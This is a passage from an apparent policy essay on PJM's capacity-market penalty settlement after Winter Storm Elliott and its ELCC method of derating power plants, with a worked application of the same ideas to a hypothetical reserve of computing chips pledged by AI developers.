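Many of the companies filed complaints with FERC. In September 2023 PJM (2023) and 80 other parties proposed a settlement that cut the penalties by 31.7 percent, with a few exceptions. PJM did not admit breaking any rule, and the settlement left the penalty rules unchanged. FERC approved the settlement that December. The American Public Power Association puts the reduced penalties at about $1.25 billion in total.

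A hypothetical example shows how such a cut can weaken the deterrent. A plant's owner expects a serious emergency once in ten years and a $10 million penalty if the plant fails, so the expected penalty is $1 million a year. Insulation and backup fuel would prevent the failure and cost $800,000 a year, so they are worth buying. If the owner is sure that a settlement will cut any penalty by 31.7 percent, the expected penalty falls to $683,000 a year, and risking the failure becomes cheaper than preventing it. If the owner thinks there is an even chance of such a cut, the expected penalty is about $842,000 a year, and the protection is still worth buying. The settlement therefore weakens the deterrent most if companies come to see it as a precedent.

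It also reduced the bonuses for plants that had delivered, because penalties fund those bonuses. Nuclear plants were due 34.5 percent of the generators' bonuses and gas plants 29.2 percent, according to Utility Dive.

There was still a good case for PJM's members to give up about $550 million in penalties to make the rest more certain. Constellation, a large owner of nuclear plants, supported the settlement because it reduced uncertainty, Utility Dive reports. Some companies that owed penalties, including Lincoln Power, were already in bankruptcy proceedings, which the settlement did not cover. A company can't pay more than it has, so a larger penalty does not always bring in more money or deter more strongly.

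Plants performed much better in the next serious cold spell, in January 2024, a month after FERC approved the settlement. Outages peaked at 16,119 MW, about a third of the level during Elliott, according to PA Environment Daily (2024). The improvement isn't good evidence that the penalties worked, because the weather was different and some of the improvement came from gas producers and pipelines, which had paid no penalties.

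The penalties might work differently on an AI developer. Most of the plants that failed in 2022 did not choose to fail, so their owners could respond to the threat of a penalty only by preparing earlier. A developer's chips would usually be working when they were requested, so it would compare the penalty with what it could earn by keeping them. It would also know whether earlier pledgers had negotiated lower penalties.

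### Counting a plant at what it adds under stress

The operator of a capacity market can also guard against shortfalls by buying more capacity than it needs and counting each plant at less than its full capacity. PJM now calculates this reduction using effective load-carrying capability (ELCC), which measures how much a resource adds to reliability when the grid is most likely to run short.

PJM adjusts the peak demand in a computer model of the grid until the grid runs short on an average of one day in ten years, according to its *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043*. Under the ELCC method, PJM then adds a small amount of one kind of resource and compares the reduction in the shortage with the reduction from the same amount of perfectly reliable capacity.

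In an invented grid, the model shows ten hours of shortage, eight in a row on one winter morning and two on a summer evening. The grid is at least 100 MW short in each hour. A perfect 100 MW plant would supply 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) over those ten hours, so a real resource's rating is the MWh it would supply in the same hours, divided by 1,000.

| 100 MW of | Winter morning, 8 hours | Summer evening, 2 hours | Total supplied | Rating |
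|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect capacity | 800 MWh | 200 MWh | 1,000 MWh | 100% |
| Gas plants, 60% available in the winter hours and 95% in the summer hours | 480 MWh | 190 MWh | 670 MWh | 67% |
| Solar panels, with no output in the winter hours and 40% in the summer hours | 0 MWh | 80 MWh | 80 MWh | 8% |
| Batteries that run for 4 hours | 400 MWh | 200 MWh | 600 MWh | 60% |

The gas plants' availability over a year, which may be 95 percent, hardly affects their rating, because the grid has power to spare in most of those hours. Their rating also depends on the other plants. If many gas plants fail in the same cold weather, they help cause the shortage, so the hours that determine the rating are those when gas plants do badly. Another gas plant with the same weakness is therefore worth less to the grid than a plant that fails at other times.

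Before the change, PJM's studies assumed that shortages were most likely at peak demand, usually in summer. For 2022/23, PJM counted solar at 38 percent and wind at 13 percent. During Elliott, wind exceeded its rating on average, while solar reached its expected output only for a few hours in the afternoons. The newer ratings put wind above solar. The figures below are from PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction*, used in the July 2026 auction, and *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*, for the auction after that.

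| Resource | Rating for 2028/29 | Rating for 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 96% |
| Demand response | 91% | 90% |
| Coal | 85% | 84% |
| Gas turbine with a second fuel | 79% | 76% |
| Gas combined cycle (a more efficient type of gas plant) | 78% | 75% |
| Gas turbine without a second fuel | 67% | 59% |
| Batteries that run for 4 hours | 59% | 57% |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 37% |
| Solar panels that follow the sun | 10% | 7% |

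To sell 1,000 MW of capacity from gas turbines, an owner needs about 1,490 MW of them at the first rating and 1,690 MW at the second. Equipment to burn a second fuel raises a turbine's rating by 12 points for 2028/29 and 17 points for 2029/30, so the owner has a reason to install it before any emergency, even without the threat of a penalty.

The rating for demand response looks generous in light of the storm. It rose partly because PJM changed its rules so that customers' obligation to cut their power use is no longer limited to certain hours, and partly because PJM revised its estimate of how much they can cut in winter. The American Public Power Association reports that the higher rating helped raise the amount of demand response bought in the 2027/28 auction from 5,531 to 7,299 MW, although customers offered about the same amount as before. The new rule may well make demand response more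 useful, but PJM will not know whether the rating is correct until another severe storm.

Derating also reveals a shortage before an emergency. In July 2026, PJM bought 138,318 MW of derated capacity and was still 6,831 MW short of its target, although it paid the highest price regulators allowed, which would total about $16 billion a year (PJM 2026). The previous auction had fallen about 6,500 MW short, according to Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. If PJM had counted every plant at full capacity, it might have seemed to have enough.

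### The same method applied to 1,000 chips

Each of the five developers in the earlier invented example pledged 1,000 chips, with a 95 percent chance of delivering them in quiet times and a 35 percent chance in a crisis. Counting such a pledge as 350 chips assumes that the reserve runs short only in a crisis. More generally, if c is the share of the shortage hours that fall in a crisis, then

rating = 0.95 × (1 − c) + 0.35 × c

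| Share of shortage hours that fall in a crisis | Rating | Chips to count |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 800 |
| 50% | 65% | 650 |
| 90% | 41% | 410 |
| 100% | 35% | 350 |

Even the lowest rating is only an average, so a reserve needs a margin on top of it. A task that needs 3,000 chips might be backed by nine such pledges, which together count as 3,150. If each developer delivers either all its chips or none, as in the earlier example, the task needs at least three of the nine to deliver, and that will happen in only 66 percent of crises.

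The 95 and 35 percent figures are invented, and nobody has the records to replace them. A proper rating would need the date and size of every call, the number and type of chips that arrived, how long they took, and how often several developers fell short together. Collecting this from calls alone would be slow. If the measured delivery rate over ten calls in crises were 35 percent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 65 percent. Narrowing that to 10 points either side would take almost 90 calls, far more than anyone would want to wait for.

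PJM learns faster because it collects records of every plant's outages, whether or not there is an emergency. Developers could similarly log how many chips of each type they could have released in each hour, including the weeks when they launched a model or investigated a security incident. The log would not show whether a developer would give up the chips when asked, so the reserve's managers would also have to make unannounced test calls, some in the developer's busiest weeks.
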